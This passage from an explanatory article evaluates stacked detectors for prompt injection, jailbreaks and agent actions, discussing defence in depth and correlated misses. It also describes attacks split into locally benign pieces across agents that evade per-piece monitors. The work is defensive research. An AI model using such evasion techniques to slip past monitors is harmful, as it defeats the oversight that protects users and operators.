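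The rules and the behavioural check never flagged the same attack, so every majority vote for an attack had to include the language model. Gemma 4 flagged everything that either of them caught, so its majority vote caught the rules' 130 attacks and the behavioural check's 28, for a total of 158. Qwen3 flagged none of the behavioural check's 28 attacks, so its majority vote gave the same result as AND. Majority voting works badly when one detector is much stronger than the others. Here, it discarded 261 of Gemma 4's 419 correct alarms because neither weak detector fired.

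In the cascade, only the patterns for "developer mode" phrases and sensitive file names can raise an alarm immediately, and the language model decides the rest of the messages. The cascade therefore gives the same answers as a union of the two patterns and the model. With Gemma 4, it avoided the extra false alarms because it left out the two looser patterns, which match common words such as "password" and "previous". Running the patterns first only saves time. They flagged 89 of the 1,000 messages, so Gemma 4, which took more than nine seconds per message, didn't have to read those.

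With Qwen3, the two strict patterns added 15 detections and 12 false alarms, about the same number of false alarms per detection as the full union. The two looser patterns added another 16 detections and 35 false alarms. At one attack in 1,000 messages, the looser patterns would be worth adding only if missing an attack did more harm than about 2,200 false alarms. A team would therefore learn more by judging each pattern separately than by judging the whole set of rules at once.

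### Moving the threshold instead

Lowering the thresholds was a simpler remedy for Qwen3's low recall. Gosmar and Dahl had fixed the thresholds before the test and used the same ones for both models, but Qwen3 tends to give lower scores. They split the data in half, chose new thresholds on one half and tested them on the other, which contained 267 attacks and 244 benign messages. For Qwen3, multiplying every threshold by 0.6 worked best on the first half, so a prompt injection score of 0.42 was enough to raise an alarm.

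On the held-out half, lowering the thresholds raised the number of attacks Qwen3 caught from 106 to 184, while false alarms rose from 4 to 10. These counts can't be compared directly with the union's 276 detections on the full set, but the rates can be roughly compared. Qwen3 with lower thresholds caught 69% of attacks at an FPR of 4.1%, while the union with the original thresholds caught 55% at 11.6%.

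The next table applies the condition to each change, again assuming one attack in 1,000 messages.

| Change | Data | Added TPR (points) | Added FPR (points) | Extra false alarms per extra attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add rules and behavioural check to Qwen3 | All messages | 11.8 | 9.4 | 800 |
| Lower Qwen3's thresholds | Held-out half | 29.2 | 2.5 | 84 |
| Lower Gemma 4's thresholds | Held-out half | 4.5 | 4.1 | 910 |

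Lowering Qwen3's thresholds caught more attacks than adding detectors did, and added about a tenth as many false alarms. That fraction is uncertain because it is based on six extra false alarms, but the 95% confidence interval for the new false positive rate (FPR), 2.0% to 6.8%, is still well below the union's FPR. Gemma 4's original thresholds were already close to the best, and lowering them added many false alarms.

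A union should therefore be compared with the best single detector both at its current threshold and at a looser one. If the single detector catches as many attacks as the union at the same FPR, the other detectors add nothing. Adding detectors to Qwen3 appeared to help largely because Qwen3's thresholds were too high. The rules and the behavioural check might still help after recalibration, but Gosmar and Dahl did not test this.

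*Combination of Different Fecal Immunochemical Tests in Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Gies, Cuk and colleagues, 2019) made a similar comparison in medicine, using nine stool tests on samples from 516 people, 216 of whom had bowel cancer or an advanced precancerous growth. The tests use different antibodies, but all detect blood. At the manufacturers' cutoffs, counting a pair as positive if either test was positive raised the TPR by a median of 1.2 percentage points and the FPR by 6.7.

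Gies and colleagues also calculated the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds. It was 0.721 for the best single test, 0.728 for the best pair and 0.716 for all nine together. The tests mostly found the same patients, so combining them helped little. Combining security detectors may also help little if they use different methods to look for the same sign of an attack.

### Learned combinations

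A learned combination uses labelled examples to decide how much weight to give each detector. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tested this with five language models on 770 benign prompts from Singapore's public service chatbots and 159 generated attacks. Each model gave a verdict and a level of confidence, which the system converted to a score between 0 and 1. A search then chose the weights and threshold that gave the highest F1 on four fifths of the prompts, and the combination was tested on the remaining fifth. This was repeated until each fifth had been the test set once.

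The best single model had an F1 of 0.880. The best pair reached 0.896, the best group of three 0.901 and the best group of four 0.899. Only four of the ten pairs beat their better member, two of the ten groups of three beat the best pair within them, and no group of four beat the best group of three within it. With 159 attacks, a few prompts can account for differences this small.

Le and colleagues suggest that extra models add conflicting signals, but overfitting is another possible explanation. If the search can give an extra model a weight of zero, adding that model should never worsen results on the prompts used to choose the weights. If the larger group then does worse on new prompts, the search has probably fitted its weights to chance patterns. A plain union avoids this problem because it has no weights, but it also can't exclude a detector that adds only false alarms.

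Gains can be larger when the detectors have been trained on different attacks. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes BAGEL, a system of nine copies of a small prompt classifier, each trained further on a different dataset. For each new prompt, a router uses surface features such as length and the share of digits to predict which copy is most suitable. The system adds four other copies at random, averages the five scores and compares the result with a threshold. Whenever a new copy joins, the system recalibrates the threshold on examples from all the datasets so far.

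On about 168,000 test prompts, BAGEL missed 9.5% of attacks at an FPR of 6.6% when it used five of its nine copies. Using all nine reduced the misses to about 8% and the FPR to about 5%. Adding members can't reduce a union's FPR, but it can reduce the FPR of an average because one copy's mistaken high score matters less when the others give low ones.

BAGEL had a higher F1 than the five systems it was compared with, but its copies had trained on other parts of the same nine datasets that supplied the test prompts. Some of the other systems were also built to detect toxic language, which many prompt attacks do not contain. Hassan and colleagues did not compare BAGEL with a single classifier trained on all nine datasets, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from combining detectors and how much from the training data. They also tested only single prompts, not conversations.

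### A scanner checked by a language model

A cascade can also use its second stage to remove false alarms. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, tested this on web vulnerabilities in two deliberately insecure practice applications. A scanner sent attack inputs to the applications and flagged suspicious responses. A language model then examined each flagged case, with a fresh copy of the response, and could clear it.

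The test had 87 real vulnerabilities and 113 benign cases. The scanner alone found 70 of the vulnerabilities and raised 21 false alarms. Six language models, working without the scanner, found at least 95% of the vulnerabilities but flagged between 50% and 85% of the benign cases. In the main version of the cascade, the second stage removed 10 of the scanner's false alarms and 16 of its real findings, leaving 11 false alarms and 54 vulnerabilities.

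The condition reverses for a stage that removes alarms. If one case in 1,000 were a real vulnerability, the check would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about 480 times as harmful as a false alarm. With the test's own mix of cases, a miss would have to be less harmful than one false alarm, which is hardly realistic.

How the scanner groups its findings also affects how well a model can filter them. It bundled 91 flagged cases into about 30 alerts, several of which contained both real and false findings. A model that must accept or reject a whole alert cannot remove the false findings in a mixed alert without losing the real ones. When Sun and colleagues had the models judge whole alerts, the best result removed nine false alarms and kept 45 vulnerabilities. Judging cases one by one with a basic prompt removed ten false alarms and kept 48 vulnerabilities. A more detailed prompt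 raised the number kept to 54, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The model removed false alarms only for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. It rejected 10 of the 12 false SQL injection findings, but also 13 of the 18 real ones. A database error message can appear in both real and false findings, and the model could rarely distinguish them from the response text. For command injection and file inclusion, it kept all 36 real findings and removed none of the 5 false ones.

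## Is a stack of detectors the same as defence in depth?

The usual argument for stacking detectors is that if one misses an attack, another may catch it. Such a stack is at most one part of defence in depth, though people often use the term for the stack alone. The term is older and broader, and means a series of barriers with different jobs, so that when one fails, the next still limits the harm.

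### Barriers with different jobs

The fullest account comes from nuclear power. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels, each of which takes effect if the previous one fails. The table lists them beside invented counterparts for an agent that might install the presentation skill described earlier, which uploads the user's finished file to an outside server.

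| Level | Nuclear plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction | Install skills only from known publishers |
| 2. Detect and control abnormal operation | Control and surveillance systems | Run detectors on skills and actions |
| 3. Control the accidents that designers foresaw | Built-in safety systems | Allow uploads only to listed servers |
| 4. Keep a severe accident from getting worse | Accident management | Cut off the agent and cancel its passwords |
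| 5. Reduce the harm outside | Off-site emergency response | Warn the people whose data leaked |

All the detectors in a stack belong to the second level. They answer the same question, which is whether something looks malicious. If every one of them says no and the system has no other defences, the attack runs to the end. The measures at the third level don't depend on that answer. A rule that allows uploads only to listed servers stops the presentation skill even if nobody has recognised it as malicious. (It also stops legitimate uploads to new servers until someone adds them to the list.)

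Detectors reduce the number of missed attacks, while containment reduces the harm from each miss. Containment therefore affects whether an extra detector is worth adding. Under the condition in the previous section, if a team makes a miss ten times less harmful, the number of false alarms worth accepting per extra attack caught also falls to a tenth.

In information security, defence in depth combines protection with ways to detect attacks, react to them and recover. In *Information Assurance*, a US Department of Defense briefing, Tyler defines the field to include restoring damaged systems.

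The nuclear advisers call independence between levels a key element of defence in depth, because a failure at one level should not spread to the next. Fires, floods and earthquakes are dangerous partly because they can damage several levels at once. Later IAEA guidance on small modular reactors still calls for adequate independence, along with redundancy and diversity. The 1996 report warns that having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant without one of them. By the same reasoning, having five detectors does not justify leaving out containment.

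In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each barrier is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* attributes the holes to errors by front-line workers and to latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed technical design. One flawed design decision can affect several barriers, so holes in different slices may share a cause.

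The Swiss cheese model fits accidents better than attacks. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes open and close at random, and that the model emphasises chance rather than deliberate action. An attacker can keep trying until something gets through, then use the same route again.

### The independence assumption

The strongest numerical case for stacking detectors assumes they miss attacks independently. If they did, two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1%, and three would miss 0.1%.

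Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate for two detectors that face the same inputs, whether or not they are independent. If p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates, then:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two detectors' misses, where each detector scores 1 for an attack it misses and 0 for one it catches. It is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks.

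If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, their joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. That is 1% if ρ is 0, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1.

A second detector still catches some of the attacks the first one misses when their misses are correlated, but it catches fewer. Suppose each detector misses 100 out of 1,000 attacks. Of the 100 that the first misses, the second catches 90 if the misses are independent and 45 if ρ is 0.5. It adds nothing only if it misses the same 100. If ρ is 0.5, a team that assumed independence would expect 10 attacks to get through when 55 would.

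The correlation between two detectors' misses, ρ, is hard to interpret without their miss rates. Suppose one detector misses 5% of attacks and another misses 20%, including all the attacks that the first one misses. The second detector catches no additional attacks, but ρ is only 0.46, because it can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal.

As the union bounds showed, however, a union raises fewer false alarms when its detectors flag the same benign items than when they flag different ones. The ideal pair would therefore miss different attacks but raise the same false alarms. Such a pair may be hard to find, because detectors that react to different signs are likely to differ in both their misses and their false alarms.

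### Why separate detectors miss the same attacks

Two detectors can have correlated misses even if neither influences the other. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, brought this argument from software reliability research to intrusion detection. Engineers had asked separate teams to write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail independently. Experiments found that the failures were quite strongly correlated, but several versions together were still much more reliable on average than one.

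The explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. For each possible attack x, let θ_A(x) be the chance that detector A misses it and θ_B(x) the chance that B does. Littlewood and Strigini assume that for any one attack, these two misses are independent. If Q_A and Q_B are the averages over all the attacks that arrive, the chance that both detectors miss the next one is:

Q_A × Q_B + the covariance of θ_A(x) and θ_B(x)

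The covariance is positive if attacks that are harder for A to detect also tend to be harder for B. The next table shows an invented example in which one attack in ten is disguised and each of the three detectors misses 10% of attacks overall.

| | Plain attacks (90%) | Disguised attacks (10%) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 3% | 73% | 10% |
| B misses | 3% | 73% | 10% |
| C misses | 11% | 1% | 10% |
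| A and B both miss | 0.09% | 53% | 5.4% |
| A and C both miss | 0.33% | 0.73% | 0.37% |

A and B together miss 5.4% of attacks, about as many as two detectors whose misses have a correlation of 0.5, even though their misses are independent within each kind of attack. A and C together miss 0.37%, which is better than the 1% they would miss if their misses were independent across all attacks. C is no more accurate than B overall, but it is weak against a different kind of attack than A and B are.

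Attackers also choose the mix of attacks. If they learn that disguise works and stop sending plain attacks, A and B together will miss 53% of attacks, while A and C together will miss less than 1%.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish several ways to pursue diversity. Separation means keeping detectors apart, for example on different computers, so that one problem doesn't disable them all. Forced diversity means building detectors by different methods, in the hope that their weaknesses will differ. Tailored diversity means choosing detectors whose known strengths cover each other's known weaknesses, as C's strengths cover A's weaknesses. In defence in depth, tailoring means making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others.

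So the two best detectors may not make the best pair. Evaluations usually publish average miss rates, which are not enough to identify the best pair. In the example, all three detectors have the same average. Littlewood and Strigini therefore ask evaluators to report results by type of attack, and by conditions such as network load where these affect detection.

### Seven safeguards around one model

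Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether safeguards for language models fail on different inputs. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is fairly easy to jailbreak, and they placed seven safeguards around it:

- Two filters look for unusual text in the prompt.
- A guard model, which is a separate language model, classifies prompts and responses.
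- Two probes, which are simple classifiers, read Vicuna's internal activations, one at an early layer of the network and one at a middle layer.
- A fixed system prompt encourages Vicuna to refuse.
- An aggregator runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns a response from the majority.

For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search looked for a prompt that would succeed despite a given safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search three times for each safeguard. They argue that the claim "these safeguards fail together" can refer to any of three quantities:

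- **Shared vulnerable requests.** Can an attacker obtain the same harmful answers past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each?
- **Shared failures on one prompt.** Does the same prompt get past both safeguards? The formula for the joint miss rate refers to this quantity.
- **Success against the whole stack.** How often does an attacker succeed when all the safeguards are running and the attack takes them all into account?

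Shared vulnerability, a single prompt that defeats both safeguards, and success against the whole stack are different things. An attacker might get every harmful answer past a text filter and every one past a guard model, but only with prompts that the other safeguard would have blocked. The two safeguards would then share every vulnerability, even though no single prompt defeated both. Testing each safeguard separately also doesn't establish whether an attack would succeed against the whole stack, because safeguards that run in sequence can change what the later ones receive.

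The correlations between safeguards for shared vulnerable requests looked high, ranging from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs without the guard model. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguard, the results of different runs had an average correlation of 0.62. The highest pair exceeded that average by only 0.026, which is well within the variation between runs.

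Much of the correlation came from the requests themselves, since some are easier than others to get Vicuna to answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for this using each request's success rate against the unprotected model, which reduced the average correlation by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the same control removed only 34%, so the share of the correlation that comes from the requests depends on the model under attack.

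Controlling for difficulty helps explain why the safeguards fail together, but doesn't reduce how often they do. In the invented example above, difficulty accounts for all of the correlation between A and B, and they still miss 5.4% of attacks instead of 1%.

To test whether safeguards fail on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 of the search's prompts past every safeguard. One text filter and one probe blocked none of them. These two had a correlation of 1 with each other, but each also had a correlation of 1 with the unprotected model. The other filter blocked 7 prompts, the other probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786. A correlation between detectors that hardly ever fire therefore cannot show whether their methods are diverse. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison, which makes the problem easy to spot.

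The guard model provided nearly all of the stack's protection. It cut the search's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no detectable difference. But how strong the guard model appeared depended on the attack, since a second kind of search succeeded against it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts.

Because the guard model left so little to measure, Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the other six safeguards as a stack.

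| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best of the six alone | 65% |
| Stack of six, predicted from tests of each member | 47% |
| Stack of six, measured | 57% |

The prediction counts the requests for which the attack succeeded against every member separately. The predicted improvement over the stack's best member was 17 percentage points, but the measured improvement was about 7. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. With the guard model included, the full stack let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

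The study covers single prompts, two small open models and two kinds of automated search, so the figures may not apply to larger systems. The gap between the predicted and actual results is a more general reason for caution, especially since other researchers have defeated safeguard pipelines stage by stage.

### Rules and language-model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the same kind of correlation for detectors that check an agent's actions before they run. One detector was a set of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges (three versions of Claude, and GPT-5.5). The test set contained 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the detectors.

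| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Of the 560 dangerous actions, 7 got past both the rules and the judge, almost exactly the number expected if their misses were independent. With the two judges, 29 got past both. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 for the two judges, close to the earlier example in which a joint miss rate of 1% becomes 5.5%.

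Yang also converts joint miss rates into a number of effective layers, which is how many independent detectors of typical accuracy would give the same result:

effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

Together, the two judges in the table are worth 1.3 layers, and the rules plus a judge are worth 2.1. Both figures count an action as caught if the detector sends it to a human for review. If review counts as a miss, any two of the four judges are worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus any one judge are worth 1.9 to 2.1.

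Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a DeepSeek judge on part of the data, and pairing it with any one of the other four judges was worth about 1.3 layers under the stricter count. Some actions are probably hard for all language models to judge. This shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it, and the cause of the rest is unclear from the data.

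Yang also did not establish that the rules and the judges are independent. The estimated correlations were near zero, but the data could not rule out a moderate correlation. On another team's collection of risky code, where every detector missed most cases, the rules and judges were about midway between independent and completely overlapping.

Detectors that use different methods can therefore still miss the same attacks. In Gosmar and Dahl's experiment, the text patterns and Gemma 4 also worked in entirely different ways, but Gemma 4 caught everything the patterns caught. If the two detectors' misses had been independent, their joint miss rate would have been 12%, but it was 16%, the same as for Gemma 4 alone.

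A detector can also be independent but weak. Yang's standard rules missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from cloud computing and related areas, which the rules were not written to cover. Even if those misses were independent of a judge's, the rules would let through about half of the actions the judge missed.

Improving one detector may not improve the stack either. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting review as a miss. But the judges already caught the actions that the new rules caught, so stacks of three judges and the rules caught no more than before. The original rules had been more useful. Adding them to each of the four possible stacks of three judges caught 86 more actions in total, while adding the fourth judge instead caught 22 more.

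These results describe a fixed set of actions. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them, leaving the judges as the only defence. Yang warns against treating two effective layers as protection against someone looking for attacks that both detectors miss.

### When one defence changes what another receives

The formulas for unions and joint misses assume that each detector receives the same input in the stack as it did when tested alone. This assumption holds for detectors that run side by side and only report verdicts. It can fail if one detector edits, removes or replaces what the next one reads.

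Alotaibi and Ahmed gave Vicuna 100 benign prompts with each safeguard separately and counted every prompt that got no answer. The unprotected model refused 8. With a single safeguard, between 8 and 39 prompts went unanswered, and 60 of the 100 went unanswered under at least one safeguard. If the refusals had been independent, that total would have been about 81. Measured this way, overlap reduced the total, as it does for an ordinary union.

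With all seven safeguards running together, 83 prompts failed, including the same 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. The system prompt changes the model's instructions, and the aggregator replaces the original prompt with altered copies. Together they caused refusals that neither had caused alone. Based on the separate tests, 90% of a second set of 400 benign prompts should have failed, but 99.5% did. Whether the system prompt was worth its false refusals depended on the attack. By itself, it raised refusals on the first set from 8% to 39%. It made no detectable difference to the first kind of search, but it cut the success rate of the second kind from 22% to 7%.

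Adding a defence can also let more attacks through. A union of fixed verdicts always catches at least as much as its best member, but *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent exception when two defences are combined in sequence. The paper studies agents that build their own skills from past experience, some of which comes from an attacker. One defence reviews new skills and keeps suspicious ones out of the agent's library. The other, a monitor, blocks actions that match a fixed list of patterns.

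In a test of 15 tasks, the monitor alone missed harmful behaviour in no tasks, the review alone missed it in one, and the two together missed it in two. The review had removed some skills from the library, so the agent chose others, whose actions didn't match the monitor's patterns.

Two tasks out of 15 could easily be due to chance, and Ying and colleagues present the test as exploratory. The combination helped on a second system, where harmful behaviour got past the monitor alone in 20% of cases and past both defences in 5%. However, the researchers had extended the monitor's patterns after seeing what it missed.

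Stacking defences does not always multiply the disruption to ordinary users. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's long-term memory. Two apply simple rules to each incoming message, one checking for suspicious phrases and the other checking who sent it. The third asks a language model whether the message looks suspicious. The fourth asks a language model whether to trust each memory the agent retrieves. The test used five long conversations with no attacks and 255 questions about their content, and Bhowmik repeated it three times.

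The full stack used 4.5% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and did not detectably reduce accuracy, although the test could have missed a drop of one or two percentage points. This was partly because the defences seldom fired. The two simple rules blocked nothing, and the third defence blocked 9 of 2,250 messages.

The memory check fired more often, withholding at least one memory from 14.9% of questions by itself. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, a reviewer who did not know the results found that 26 were relevant to the question. Only three of those 26 omissions turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of these false alarms.

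In the full stack, the share of questions that lost a memory fell to 8.0%. An ordinary union would have flagged at least as much as the memory check did alone. Most of the difference came from one conversation in which the third defence blocked a single message, and blocking a message changes which memories the agent stores afterwards. Bhowmik therefore does not count the fall as a benefit of stacking.

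## Why can detectors that check parts miss an attack made of harmless parts?

Detectors can miss an attack because it is hard to judge, or because each detector reads only one part of it and each part is harmless on its own. In the second case, a better detector that reads the same part does not help.

### Reading a secret and sending data out

Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 benign sessions. In 10% of them it reads a secret, such as a password, but sends no data out. In another 10% it sends data to an outside server but reads no secret. In 0.1% it does both, for example to log in to a customer's server and install an update. In 10 other sessions, all of them attacks, the agent reads a secret and sends it to the attacker.

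Both acts are common because both are useful. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker may have written, and can communicate externally. Each ability has ordinary uses, and many agents have all three.

One detector examines each read and another examines each send. On their own, the reads and sends in the attacks look just like the benign ones.

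| Rule | Attacks caught (of 10) | Benign sessions flagged (of 10,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore ordinary reads and sends | 0 | 0 | no alarms |
| Flag every read of a secret | 10 | 1,010 | 1% |
| Flag every read and every send (union) | 10 | 2,010 | 0.5% |
| Flag a read and a send in the same session | 10 | 10 | 50% |

If the team tunes both detectors to ignore ordinary acts, the detectors miss every attack. If the team makes them sensitive to any read or send, their union catches all ten attacks but also flags a fifth of benign sessions. The union is then worse than either detector alone, because each already catches every attack and the other adds only false alarms.

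The rule on the pair works because the combination is 1,000 times as common in attack sessions as in benign ones. In this example, the team could get the same rule by combining the two sensitive detectors' verdicts with AND instead of OR. But it would have to know in advance to look for these two acts together. It would also have to run two detectors that are useless by themselves, since each flags at least 100 benign sessions for every attack.

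*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that uses a version of the pair rule. The system checks an agent's tool calls before they run and has rules for seven known dangerous sequences, including data theft and credential harvesting. According to the paper, most guardrails in production judge one call at a time.

In real traffic, a rule that links reads to sends has to establish both that the agent is sending what it read and that it shouldn't. Zhang and colleagues built a system that compares outgoing content with content the agent has read earlier. It refused at least one action in 6 of 11 benign file-processing tasks, because people often have good reasons to reuse what they read. It also refused one forbidden request to delete emails in a simulated mailbox, but let it through after the agent rewrote the parameters.

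### The limit on a single view

In the example, all the attack sessions contain a read, but only about 10% of benign sessions do, so checking whether a session contains a read helps tell them apart. A detector that scores each read separately can't use this difference. If the attack's reads look like any other reads, it will flag attack reads and benign reads equally often.

Hu and Wang turn this into a limit on every possible detector. A detector may still catch a locally benign attack, whose parts all look harmless in the detector's view, because a harmless part can be unusual. A long run of random-looking characters harms nobody, but few ordinary messages contain one. Hu and Wang therefore add a statistical condition.

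It uses the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let P_ben,i be the distribution of what the detector sees at part i in benign traffic, and P_att,i the distribution of what it sees there in attacks. An attack is ε-locally indistinguishable if, for every part i:

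TV(P_ben,i, P_att,i) ≤ ε

The limit follows in one step. A detector that reads one part flags some set F of possible observations. Its TPR is the probability that an attack's part falls in F, and its FPR is the probability that a benign part does. These are the probabilities of a single event under the two distributions, so they can't differ by more than the total variation distance:

TPR − FPR = P_att,i(F) − P_ben,i(F) ≤ ε

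A detector that decides partly at random does no better. If it flags observation o with probability φ(o), then:

TPR − FPR = Σ φ(o) × (P_att,i(o) − P_ben,i(o))

The sum is largest when φ(o) is 1 for every observation that is more common in attacks and 0 for the rest. The observations where φ(o) is 1 again form a fixed set, so the same limit applies.

If ε is 0.02, a detector with an FPR of 1% can catch at most 3% of attack parts. Its AUROC can be at most ½ + ε − ε²/2, or about 0.52. The proof holds for any detector size, training data or method, so a stronger model with the same input has the same limits.

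Researchers had already used this kind of bound in a debate about detecting text written by AI. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) showed that the best possible detector gets worse as the distribution of AI text approaches that of human text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) pointed out that a detector can judge many samples together. If the two distributions differ at all, the total variation distance between collections of AI samples and collections of human samples approaches 1 as the collections grow.

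Weak evidence from the parts of an attack can likewise add up, but only if a detector combines it before deciding. Suppose each attack part has a 55% chance of having some harmless trait and each benign part has a 50% chance, so ε is 0.05. A detector that counts the trait across 1,000 independent parts and flags totals above 525 would catch about 94% of attacks at an FPR of about 5%. A union that raised an alarm at any part with the trait would flag practically every session.

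### The limit on a union

Suppose a union checks K parts and its detector for part i has a false positive rate of FPRᵢ. The chance that it flags an attack is at most the sum of the chances for the separate parts, and each of those is at most FPRᵢ + ε. Therefore:

union TPR ≤ FPR₁ + FPR₂ + … + FPR_K + Kε

Hu and Wang prove the same result in an appendix, using the actual distance at each part instead of ε. Only the last term comes from evidence of an attack, and the rest is what the detectors would catch by flagging parts at random. If there are five parts, the FPR on each is 0.2% and ε is 0.001, the union catches at most 1.5% of attacks.

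A team can raise this bound by making the detectors more sensitive, but false alarms then accumulate across the K checks. The bound is also weak when an attack has many parts that each leave a small clue. With 50 parts and an ε of 0.01, Kε is 0.5, so the bound allows a union to catch half the attacks.

The bound compares the union's TPR with the sum of its members' FPRs. The union's own FPR can be much lower than that sum when the members raise false alarms on the same inputs. A union can therefore do better than guessing even when none of its members can, as an example with two bits shows.

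In benign traffic the two bits always agree, and 00 and 11 are equally common. In attacks they always differ, and 01 and 10 are equally common. Each detector reads one bit and fires if that bit is 1.

| Rule | Benign items flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First bit is 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Second bit is 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Union of the two | 50% | 100% |
| The bits differ | 0% | 100% |

Each bit is a fair coin in both kinds of traffic, so ε is 0 and neither detector on its own does better than guessing. Their union does better than guessing because the detectors raise false alarms on the same benign items, while each attack sets off exactly one detector. The union keeps some information about how the parts relate, but less than a rule that reads both bits does.

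If the bits instead differed in benign traffic and agreed in attacks, the union would flag every benign item and only half the attacks. The read-and-send example is closer to this case, since reading and sending occur together in attacks but rarely in benign sessions.

Even in the favourable case, the gain is small for a union with few false alarms. No member's FPR can exceed the union's, so the bound implies:

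union TPR ≤ K × (union FPR + ε)

If ε is 0, a union of two detectors with a combined FPR of 1% catches at most 2% of attacks. The two-bit union catches every attack only because it flags half of all benign items.

These limits do not apply to a detector that checks the parts together, because the distance between the assembled objects can be large even when it is zero for every part.

### Removing the evidence step by step

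Hu and Wang tested the idea on an attack spread across three AI agents. Each agent contributes a piece of a report, and a final agent assembles the pieces into a program that steals credentials. The researchers kept the program the same and varied how much evidence of the program each piece contained.

The researchers compared three kinds of monitor. The first follows data along visible paths from an untrusted source to a sensitive destination. The second checks one piece at a time for statistical anomalies. The third inspects the assembled object and identifies it by a marker they planted, so it serves as a control, not a practical detector.

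| Evidence left in a single piece | Path monitor, AUROC | Single-piece monitor, AUROC | Assembled view, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible data path | 1.00 | 0.86–0.87 | 1.00 |
| No path, but suspicious-looking text | 0.50 | 0.92–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mostly ordinary words | 0.50 | 0.63–0.71 | 1.00 |
| Locally benign | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The single-piece monitor failed gradually as the researchers removed the clues it relied on, not as soon as they split the attack. Its AUROC of 0.60 in the last row is still slightly better than chance, which suggests that those pieces still differed slightly from benign ones.

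Hu and Wang ran a stronger test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections that comes with its own neural detector. The detector's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84 on attacks that were simply split, but fell to about 0.50 when the pieces were locally benign. Joining the pieces into one longer text did not help. A monitor that scored whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into a single object separated the attacks from benign traffic perfectly.

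In 50 runs against each of four open models, the locally benign attack succeeded 58% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 78% on Qwen2.5-7B, and every time on two larger Qwen models. Neither the path monitor nor the single-piece monitor lowered these rates. The single-piece monitor did stop every attack when the pieces still contained suspicious text.

A gate that decoded the assembled pieces before the final agent ran them stopped the locally benign attack every time. However, Hu and Wang had given it the family of encodings the attack used. A defender would not normally know this, so they present the gate as an upper limit on what a monitor could achieve.

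Some of the results are less clear than the theory. In a further test, the researchers varied the number of pieces. At two, three and five pieces, the single-piece monitor caught no attacks, but its AUROC was 0 rather than the 0.5 expected from chance. Every attack scored as less suspicious than every benign case, so reversing the scores would have separated the two perfectly. Single pieces therefore still contained information that distinguished attacks from benign cases, but the monitor scored it in the wrong direction. At ten pieces, the monitor caught 90% of attacks.

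In another test, each piece contained a readable slice of the program. The statistical monitor performed at chance, but a simple check for computer code in each piece separated attacks from benign text perfectly. A local detector can therefore fail because it is weak, even when the pieces it checks contain evidence of an attack. The AgentDojo result better supports the claim about strong detectors, although a different local detector might have found evidence there too. Hu and Wang measured AUROC but did not estimate the total variation distance.

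### A wider view and the right representation

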